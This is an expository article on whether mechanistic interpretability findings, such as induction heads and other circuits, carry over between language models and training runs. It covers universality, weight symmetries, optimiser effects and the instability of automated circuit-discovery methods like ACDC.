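# Whether mechanistic interpretability findings generalise across models and training runs, and how training order shapes circuits

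## What it means for two models to share a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers usually find a circuit in one model from a single training run, which doesn't establish whether other models have the same circuit. To answer that question, they must first define "the same".

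The cognitive scientist Sean Trott illustrates the problem in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* with a hypothetical finding about Pythia-14m, a small public language model with six layers and four attention heads (components explained below) in each layer. Suppose a researcher shows that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 track which adjectives belong to which noun. Another team then trains the same design on the same text with a new random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. What should that team expect to find?

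If one model's circuit uses heads 1 and 2 in layer 4, another model's circuit will use heads with the same numbers only by luck, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out. We might still expect that some heads in the second model do the same job, that they sit in about the same layer, and that they form at about the same stage of training. Any one of these could be true without the others.

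### Transformers, features and circuits

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. At each position in the text it maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, slightly simplified, one layer turns the stream h into h″ in two steps:

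h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads, which move information from some positions in the text to others. MLP stands for a multilayer perceptron, a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention term is a sum over the heads, so their order does not matter. Swapping head 1 and head 2, along with their weights, does not change what the model computes, so a head's number carries no information.

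A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). The nodes of a circuit can be features or whole components such as attention heads. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to extract features. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The resulting features depend on how the autoencoder was trained as well as on the model.

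Researchers show that a component matters by intervening on it. In ablation, they remove or neutralise the component and measure how much worse the model performs. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with one from another input or another model and measure how the output changes. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at points during training, so that others can find out when a circuit formed.

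### The induction head

One of the most studied circuits in language models completes repeated text. Take a passage that contains the words "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, reaches "Mrs" again. An induction head is an attention head that raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token. In general form, after the sequence [A][B] … [A] it promotes [B], whatever A and B happen to be. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how, by analysing the weights of a small transformer that had two layers and no MLPs:

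1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies into each position information about the token just before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, "Mrs", with this shifted information at every earlier position. The best match is at "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from there to the current position and raises its logit.

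Attention heads perform the comparison in step 2 by multiplying a vector from the current position (the query) with a vector from each earlier position (the key). In an induction head, the key at each position describes the token before it. An ordinary transformer needs an earlier attention layer to put that information into the key, so one-layer models do not form induction heads.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour so that they could look for them in models too large to reverse-engineer. They fed the model a random sequence of tokens, repeated. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and its output raises that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head cannot do this by relying on memorised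 facts about which words go together.

The mechanism can also cause mistakes. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" precedes "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that their models became worse at predicting this first "Potter" as induction heads formed during training, because the models now predicted "Dursley". Ablation gave stronger evidence, since removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the improvement in prediction from early to late tokens in a passage.

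### What can differ between two models

Two models can differ in size, architecture, initial weights, the content and order of their training data, the optimiser (the procedure that uses errors to update the weights) and its settings, and any later fine-tuning. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" by its architecture, initial weights and dataset. This definition omits data order and the optimiser, although both can vary between runs. Changing the random seed usually alters both the initial weights and the data order, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

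A finding can therefore recur across many models while most of the list remains untested. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, which had between one and forty layers and included several changes of architecture. Their results are good evidence that induction heads form in models of different sizes. However, they trained each model only once and gave all the models on a given dataset the same examples in the same order, so they did not test the effect of data order or compare runs that differed only in the seed.

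### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they called universality. They studied image classifiers and presented the claim as speculative. Their evidence was that two kinds of low-level feature appeared in four different vision architectures. One kind responds to curves, and the other responds to boundaries between fine detail and smooth texture, which often mark the edge of an object.

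They called this evidence "anecdotal" and specified what better evidence would require. Researchers would have to show that the same feature forms in many models, not just a correlated one. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures but are different features. Researchers would then have to find the same pattern of weights connecting these shared features, over several layers, in each model.

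Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If universality is mostly false, they write, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Trott argues that even if automated tools could soon find any model's circuits on demand, so that nobody needed to extrapolate from one model to another, researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how models resemble one another. That seems right, though it makes generality more useful for understanding models than for saving labour.

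Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality claims only that models share underlying principles, which each model implements with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The small networks they trained on a family of algebraic tasks all used one general algorithm, but its components varied with the random seed. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Barez and colleagues also find more support for the weak version as of late 2026, citing attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. They consider strong universality less well supported, partly because the usual measures of similarity between models have proved fragile.

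Weak universality is easier to satisfy the more loosely one describes the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which any model can be described as a single internal step, "compute the answer". Two models with identical outputs share that description whatever happens inside them. A claim of weak universality is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the level of detail at which the models are supposed to agree.

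### Five axes of correspondence

Trott replaces the single question of whether two circuits are the same with five narrower ones, borrowing the approach from neuroscience. No two brains match cell for cell, and neuroscientists still compare cell types by their gene expression, connections, activity over time and apparent function. The corresponding claims about attention heads look like this:

| Axis | Form of the claim |
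|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do X exist in all of these models |
| Position | Heads that do X sit about halfway through the layers |
| Development | Heads that do X form after about two billion tokens of training |
| Relation | Heads that do X come in the layer directly after heads that do Y |
| Configuration | The weights of heads that do X lie in one region of weight space |

Trott regards induction heads as promising on the first four. They are a good test of the scheme because the details are more mixed than his assessment suggests.

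The case that models share a circuit is strong when circuits are compared by function. Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the random-token test in every ordinary model they examined with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters. But whether two heads share a function depends on the test. One head in their largest model passes this test but does more than copy, since it also links words in an English sentence to their French and German counterparts. In a six-layer model, ablating a lone induction head had the opposite of the usual effect on the model's use of context. Trott describes the functional axis in two ways, as meeting a functional definition and as producing similar changes under knock-out, and this head matches its counterparts in other models only on the first.

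Position is a looser criterion for a shared circuit. Trott cites Olsson and colleagues for the claim that induction heads occupy similar relative depths in different models. In Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model, however, an induction head that translates is in layer 7 and one that copies literally is in layer 21, roughly a sixth and a half of the way through. If two induction heads in one model can be that far apart, "similar relative depth" can only mean a broad range, which excludes the first layer because induction heads need an earlier attention layer. The simpler previous-token heads also varied in position in Trott's measurements on Pythia models, where they were much more consistent in when they formed than in where.

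Models of very different sizes can form induction heads at a similar point in training, but that point depends on training settings. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training across a wide range of model sizes. (For the largest models they had only about 15 checkpoints, mostly spaced by doublings, so the timing there is coarse.) *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports experiments that varied the batch size, which is the amount of text processed between updates of the weights, and the context size, which is the length of each passage. With smaller batches and shorter contexts, induction heads formed after fewer tokens but more training steps. Two models can therefore both have induction heads but form them at different times, and which model forms them first can depend on whether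 time is measured in tokens or steps.

Induction heads differ most clearly in relation, meaning how they work with other heads in a circuit. Trott writes that they share a relational structure "by definition", since they belong to a circuit with a previous-token head. That is true if they are defined by the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, but not under the behavioural definition that Olsson and colleagues adopted. Olsson and colleagues knew of exceptions, and in GPT-2 they found evidence of a different arrangement, which they called "pointer arithmetic". There, the earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves that copy's position. The induction head shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there. The resulting behaviour is the same, but the earlier head does a different job, and its information enters through the induction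 head's query instead of its key.

They also built an exception on purpose. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets separately for each head. This supplies the shift directly, with no need for a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change went through the same abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models never show. Here the function survives although the relation has nothing left to refer to.

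Configuration is the hardest axis to define. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, changes the individual weights but not the model's behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* formalises the same point for circuits. Changing the coordinates of the internal variables, with a matching change in the functions that link them, yields another circuit that is just as faithful to the model. Comparing raw weights between two models is therefore nearly meaningless, and a useful comparison has to use quantities that rotation doesn't change.

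Elhage and colleagues computed one such quantity by multiplying each head's matrices into tables that relate tokens directly to tokens, then measuring how positive the tables' eigenvalues were. Positive eigenvalues are a rough sign that a head matches or copies the same or similar tokens. In the two-layer model they analysed, all the induction heads were among those with the most positive eigenvalues in both the matching table and the copying table. This may be the closest thing so far to a configurational signature, though it summarises the weights and hardly specifies a location in weight space. Trott knew of no study that had tested the configurational axis for induction heads across models. The signature should also fail for induction heads that use pointer arithmetic, because they match positions rather than tokens.

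Trott grants that function is probably the only axis on which two circuits strictly have to match to count as the same, and compares this to evolution, where different systems often reach the same end by different means. But Trott argues that the other four axes are still useful, because agreement on them strengthens the claim that two circuits are the same, and disagreement is informative if it can be traced to some other difference between the models.

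Another, more practical reason is that people often study a circuit in order to intervene on it, and an intervention acts on the parts. Someone who had studied only the small models of Elhage and colleagues would predict that ablating the previous-token head disables the induction head. But a one-layer smeared-key model has no such head to ablate, and to the extent that GPT-2 relies on pointer arithmetic, the same ablation would leave its induction largely intact.

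## Why identical behaviour need not mean identical internals

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry as a change to the weights that does not change the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises. The two symmetries that matter most when researchers compare circuits are reordering neurons and rotating the residual stream.

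### Reordering neurons

Take a network with one input x and one hidden layer of three neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and the output is a weighted sum:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(x − 1) − 4·ReLU(x − 2)

A network with three hidden neurons computes 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 4ReLU(x − 2). At x = 3 the neurons have activations 3, 2 and 1, so the output is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. A second network has the same neurons and weights, but ReLU(x − 1) comes first, ReLU(x − 2) second and ReLU(x) third. Its output at x = 3 is 2 − 4 + 6 = 4, and the two networks agree for every other x because only the order of the terms differs. Yet ablating "neuron 1" at x = 3 lowers the output to −2 in the first network and to 2 in the second.

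Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, give the general rule for a transformer's MLP. Write the MLP as W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ acts on each neuron separately. For any permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector, the following replacement gives the same output:

W₁ → PW₁,  b₁ → Pb₁,  W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

The activation function φ acts on every neuron in the same way, so reordering the neurons before applying φ gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. Pᵀ then undoes the reordering P. Three neurons have 6 possible orders, and a layer of 256 neurons has more than 10⁵⁰⁰.

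Theus and colleagues point out that attention heads can split as well as change places. If two heads attend to the same positions as an original head, and one produces 30% of its output and the other 70%, together they produce the same output as the original. So two models with identical behaviour need not match head for head.

### Rotating the residual stream

Let h be the residual stream at some position and R a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. (Reflections work too.) Change the weights as follows:

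- every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into vectors: W → RW
- every matrix that reads from the stream, including the one that produces the logits: W → WRᵀ

The stream is now Rh instead of h. Each reading matrix computes WRᵀRh = Wh, as before, and the additions along the stream still work because Ra + Rb = R(a + b). Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) proved this result in *SliceGPT* and used it to compress models. They rotated the stream so that its least important directions lined up with single coordinates, then deleted those coordinates.

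The proof depends on the normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before each block reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. Many versions also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, which breaks the symmetry unless one first absorbs the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices, as *QuaRot* (2024) does. LayerNorm, an older alternative, subtracts the average of the coordinates. This singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so a LayerNorm model as stored doesn't allow arbitrary rotations. Ashkboos and colleagues show that moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream gives an equivalent RMSNorm model that does.

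In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied the rotation to a trained language model that used a version of RMSNorm with only one scale. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, barely changed, and the change was much smaller than the differences they saw between random seeds.

### How the optimiser breaks the symmetry

Elhage and colleagues found that between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 residual stream coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. If no direction in the residual stream were special, a large feature should spread over many coordinates. Replacing LayerNorm with a version unaffected by rotation did not remove the extreme values, which the researchers provisionally attributed to Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers.

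Adam divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so its path depends on the choice of axes. If the gradient for two weights is (2, 1), plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 2:1, whichever axes are used. Adam's first step changes both by about the same amount. But if the axes are rotated so that the whole gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves along that axis alone, which changes the original weights in the ratio 2:1.

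Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the explanation by training GPT-2 models with different optimisers. They measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for values on a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The SGD model also predicted text worst, so it might have lacked extreme values because it was less well trained. But when they ran Adam in randomly rotated axes, the extreme values disappeared with no loss of performance, which is strong evidence that Adam's usual axes cause them.

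*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo respect rotations, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion, signSGD and Adafactor do not. Singh studied rotations inside attention heads, where queries and keys affect attention only through their product, and not rotations of the residual stream. Two transformers that initially computed the same function, but with differently rotated heads, diverged at Adam's first step. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%. *DGA-Muon* (2026) reports that developers have used Muon for frontier open-weight models such as Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. However, *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) notes that Muon usually trains only the hidden layers, while Adam trains the rest.

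Adam treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, but it doesn't give any particular axis a fixed meaning. Reordering the coordinates doesn't change how Adam updates each one, and the usual random initialisation doesn't favour any of them. Two models trained with Adam may therefore both have coordinates with extreme values, but there is no reason for these to be at the same indices.

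### One network, many explanations

When two networks differ only by a symmetry, an explanation of one becomes an explanation of the other once the labels are changed. A separate problem arises within a single network with fixed weights, where several explanations can pass every test and still disagree about what the parts compute. The explanation is then "non-identifiable", a term from statistics.

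Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. For instance, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

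They searched for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use. One starts with the circuit. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, finding an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The other way starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that carry out its steps. Researchers test a match by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change inside the network and checking that the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between algorithm and neurons, including some for each algorithm.

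These totals exaggerate the variety, because two circuits that differ by a single neuron count separately, and one algorithm mapped to two different sets of neurons counts twice. The success of both algorithms is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how one counts. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Non-uniqueness also appears in language models,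 although Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the alternative circuits they extracted were functionally interchangeable.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defends some non-uniqueness as an acceptable consequence of comparing models at different levels of detail. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously apply to the XOR case, where Méloux and colleagues described every candidate at the level of logic gates.

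If one team finds algorithm A in one model and another team finds algorithm B in a second, both explanations may fit both models. Agreement between the teams is also weaker evidence than it looks if they tested only one candidate explanation. A fair comparison would run the same search on both models and test each model's explanation on the other.

### Reasons to expect convergence

Training runs that minimise the same loss on the same data can still reach different solutions if the loss does not restrict them tightly. Singh had nine optimisers reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. All nine fitted the measurements almost exactly but arrived at different matrices, so a low training loss did not determine even the function learned, let alone the mechanism behind it. Gradient descent and the three other rotation-respecting methods each got within a relative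 error of 0.3 at their best setting, while Adam's error stayed above 0.55 at every learning rate that fitted the data.

Suppose, then, that two language models do have the same function. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove that their final representations must be closely related. Let f(x) be a model's last vector after reading text x, and g(y) its vector for token y, so that the logit of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y). If a second model, with vectors f* and g*, gives every token the same probability after every text, the gaps between logits must agree for any reference token y₀:

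f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)] = f*(x)·[g*(y) − g*(y₀)]

When the token differences in brackets point in enough independent directions, these equations can be solved to give f(x) = Mf*(x), with the same matrix M for all texts. This was already known for models with vectors of the same size. Marconato and colleagues extended it to models whose vectors differ in size and to representations that don't fill their space, where M relates only the parts that affect predictions. Under further conditions, a linear pattern holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. One such pattern is the step from "easy" to "easiest" running parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

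Standard language models compute logits in this form. But the theorem requires two models to give exactly equal probabilities, and separately trained models don't. It also covers only the last vector, so the layers that produce it, where the circuits are, could still differ. Even the angles between final representations need not match, because M can stretch the space.

Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, start from the symmetry of the task and derive what the weights must be. Their simplest case is a neuron that receives d numbers arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and whose output stays the same when the whole pattern shifts round. The argument has three steps:

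1. Shifting the input is equivalent to shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights must compute the same function.
2. Assume that two sets of weights of equal size compute the same function only if they differ by a phase, meaning a complex number of size 1. Each shift then multiplies the weights by a phase.
3. Successive shifts multiply their phases, and d single-place shifts return to the start. Only waves satisfy this: w(g) = u·exp(−2πikg/d), where g is the place on the circle, k is a whole number that sets the frequency and u is a constant.

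The full theorem covers any finite group, which is a finite set of reversible transformations that can be applied one after another. If the weights of different neurons are also orthonormal (at right angles and of equal length), the layer contains the group's Fourier transform, with every frequency present. Networks trained on modular addition learn Fourier solutions.

Large language models meet few of these assumptions. Their weights are real numbers, and no known finite group of changes to a text leaves the right prediction unchanged. Marchetti and colleagues leave open whether attention fits their framework, and their result covers only the first layer of deep networks. They also assume that the network is already invariant and don't prove that training makes it so.

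*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a result closer to real language. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that if it depends only on that interval, a word-embedding model (a simple model that learns one vector per word from such co-occurrences) will arrange the months in a loop. This happens because a table of co-occurrences that depends only on distance round a circle has sine and cosine waves as its main patterns, and the word vectors encode those patterns. The proof also assumes that the words are evenly spaced and that the vectors have enough dimensions.

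Text approximately satisfies the symmetry assumption. The proof doesn't cover large language models, which learn from much more than pairs of words, but the predicted shapes closely match their internal representations. The loop persisted in word embeddings even after researchers removed every sentence containing two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. This seems the best theoretical reason to expect language models to share features, since the geometry comes from data that all the runs share. However, the models may still use the loop differently.

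### What should match between runs

Theus and colleagues offer some evidence that real training runs differ partly by symmetry. They aligned separately trained GPT-2 models by reordering neurons and heads and rotating the residual stream, then blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. The blends had little or no extra loss, whereas reordering alone often left a barrier of higher loss between the models. Low loss in the blends doesn't prove that the circuits are the same, but it would be surprising if the models' internals had nothing in common.

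If two runs find the same solution up to symmetry, they should match in everything the symmetries preserve, including what each head or neuron does, which components feed which, and the angles between features in the residual stream. Neuron indices, head indices and raw coordinates should match only by chance. Consistent with this, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports apparently random rotations between separately trained models. Depth is less clear, because these symmetries never move a head to another layer, but none of the convergence theorems requires the same head to appear at the same depth in two runs.

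Runs that find different algorithms may share only their outputs. For language models, no theorem here rules that out.

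## Repeating the analysis on one fixed model

When an analysis finds different circuits in two models, the models may really differ, or the method may produce different results each time someone runs it. Repeating the analysis on a single model shows how much the results vary because of the method alone.

Suppose a researcher searches model A for the circuit behind some task and finds ten connections. A second search of model A, using new prompts for the same task, also finds ten, six of which were on the first list. The Jaccard index, the usual measure of overlap, divides the number of connections on both lists by the number on at least one, giving 6/14, or 0.43. The researcher then searches model B, matches its heads to those in A, and finds that six of B's ten connections correspond to ones on the first list, so the overlap is again 0.43.

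The overlap of 0.43 between the two models does not show whether they differ. The researcher could have got the same number if model B had been an exact copy of model A, but a method this variable could also easily miss a real difference. If the two searches of model A had instead shared nine of their ten connections, an overlap of 9/11 or 0.82, then 0.43 between the models would have been evidence that they differ.

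### How ACDC finds a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, a widely used search method, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects one component to a later component that reads its output from the residual stream. For GPT-2 Small, this graph has about 32,000 edges.

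The user supplies prompts that produce the behaviour and corrupted prompts that don't. One of the test tasks uses sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", after which GPT-2 Small prefers two-digit numbers above 17. In the corrupted prompts, the first year ends in 01, so it rules out almost nothing. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with every edge in place and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
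2. At each component, pick one incoming edge and patch in the activation from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from those of the full model, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree.
4. If this replacement raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Repeat for every edge. The edges that remain are the circuit.

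On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

Each decision in this search depends on the earlier ones. Suppose two heads supply the same information and the model needs only one. Removing the first head's edge does little harm, so ACDC drops it. The second head's edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. If the search had visited the heads in the opposite order, it would have kept the first head's edge instead. The user chooses the order, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it changed their results. Slightly different prompts can also change which edge ACDC keeps if both edges are close to the threshold.

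### Seventy-five circuits for two-step copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task resembles the random-token test for induction heads. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again. It should then predict the sixth word. In the corrupted prompts, other random words replace the repeated five.

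They took the words from four bands, according to how often each word occurs in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. For each of these five conditions they generated three separate sets of prompts, which made 15 circuits per model and 75 in all. The average overlaps were:

| Model | Same band, different prompts | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
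| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Word frequency has a small effect on which edges ACDC selects. In the largest model, circuits from different bands have an overlap of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for two circuits from the same band. The gap is small in every model, though its confidence interval always excludes zero. The low overlaps in the right-hand column are therefore not good evidence on their own that the larger models process rare and common words through different circuits.

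To find out whether it also affects the computation, the researchers tested each circuit on prompts they had not used to find it. Circuits did about as well on a new set of prompts from the same band as on the original set, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. The researchers also took edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition and added them to a common core. This raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in the edges' own condition. Edges specialised for rare words, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. Only 1–2% of these edges appeared in all three searches of their own condition, which suggests that ACDC selected most of them by chance.

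The size of the common core depends heavily on how it is defined. Edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges selected in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Even in the largest model, the edges selected in all five conditions included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. An intersection of noisy lists shrinks with each new list, so a small intersection across many models wouldn't show that the models have little in common.

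Calling the largest model's circuits "interchangeable" slightly overstates the result. Circuits from its two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since ACDC kept more edges for rare words. A second task, subject-verb agreement, supports this explanation. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on that task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The edges specific to one band still transferred well, at 94–99%.

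In another test, which did not use the circuits, the team copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. But this worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the result is weaker evidence of how it does so.

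### Scoring a circuit too generously

Researchers usually score a circuit by running it with everything else corrupted. In edge-level scoring, only the selected edges carry normal activations. In source-level scoring, a component with one selected edge sends normal activations along all its outgoing edges, including those the search rejected.

Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the strict common core both ways. Source-level scoring raised its accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest. So in the largest model, a set of edges that failed on at least 85% of prompts could look nearly complete. Anyone using source-level scores to compare circuits between two models could conclude that a partial circuit from each was enough, even though much of the accuracy depended on the rejected edges.

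A test that finds no difference in function is informative only if it could have detected one. To check this, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed in six of them that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. This time the same tests found a clear difference. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

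This makes the main result much more convincing, although a built-in split between heads and MLPs is probably easier to detect than a subtle one in a trained language model. The tests could also have missed a same-band advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so rare and common words could still use the same edge at different positions, or different features within one component. The study covers one family of models and two simple tasks. It ran only three searches per condition, but the 75 circuits for the copying task alone took about 736 GPU-hours.

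### Variation from prompts and settings

Faster methods estimate the importance of every edge at once. EAP-IG scores each edge by multiplying the difference between its normal and corrupted activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. It averages the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. It then averages each edge's score over all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

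Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, so that each dataset repeated some prompts and omitted others. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. With newly generated prompts it was 0.790, and with paraphrased prompts 0.799, although the last figure leaves out one of the three tasks. The low figure may partly reflect the resampling procedure, because one would expect new prompts to change a circuit at least as much as resampling the old ones does.

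Some of the variation is present even without approximation. When the effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small was measured exactly, by intervening on the edge, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the simplest gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. An average over a limited number of such scores is uncertain, and when a cutoff determines which edges are included in the circuit, small changes in the average can add or remove edges.

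Changing the settings had larger effects. On the task with the years, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. On another task, where the model had to work out who receives the bottle in "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", one pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.071, or a single shared edge. But every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour, their instability is a problem with the method and is little evidence about the model.

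Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. That seems a sensible condition for publishing a list of edges, but it would be a poor test of whether the underlying mechanism is real. None of the Pythia models in the table above reaches 0.8 even within one band, yet their circuits mostly work on each other's prompts.

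### Certifying the stable part

One response to this instability is to keep only the parts of a circuit that consistently reappear when the dataset is resampled. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example in the dataset with probability p, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the method includes an edge in more than a share τ of the runs, with enough statistical confidence, the edge goes into the circuit. If it excludes the edge in more than that share, the edge stays out. The procedure abstains on all other edges and leaves them out too.

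This gives a mathematical guarantee. Suppose someone later edits r of the examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all r of them, and the edit then makes no difference. An edge's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and the edge keeps a majority as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One edit could lower the share from 0.95 to 0.55, but two could lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one edit to a set of 50 images. For the years task in GPT-2 Small, they used p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, and the guarantee covers 50 edits to 100 prompts. However, each run then uses only about one prompt on average.

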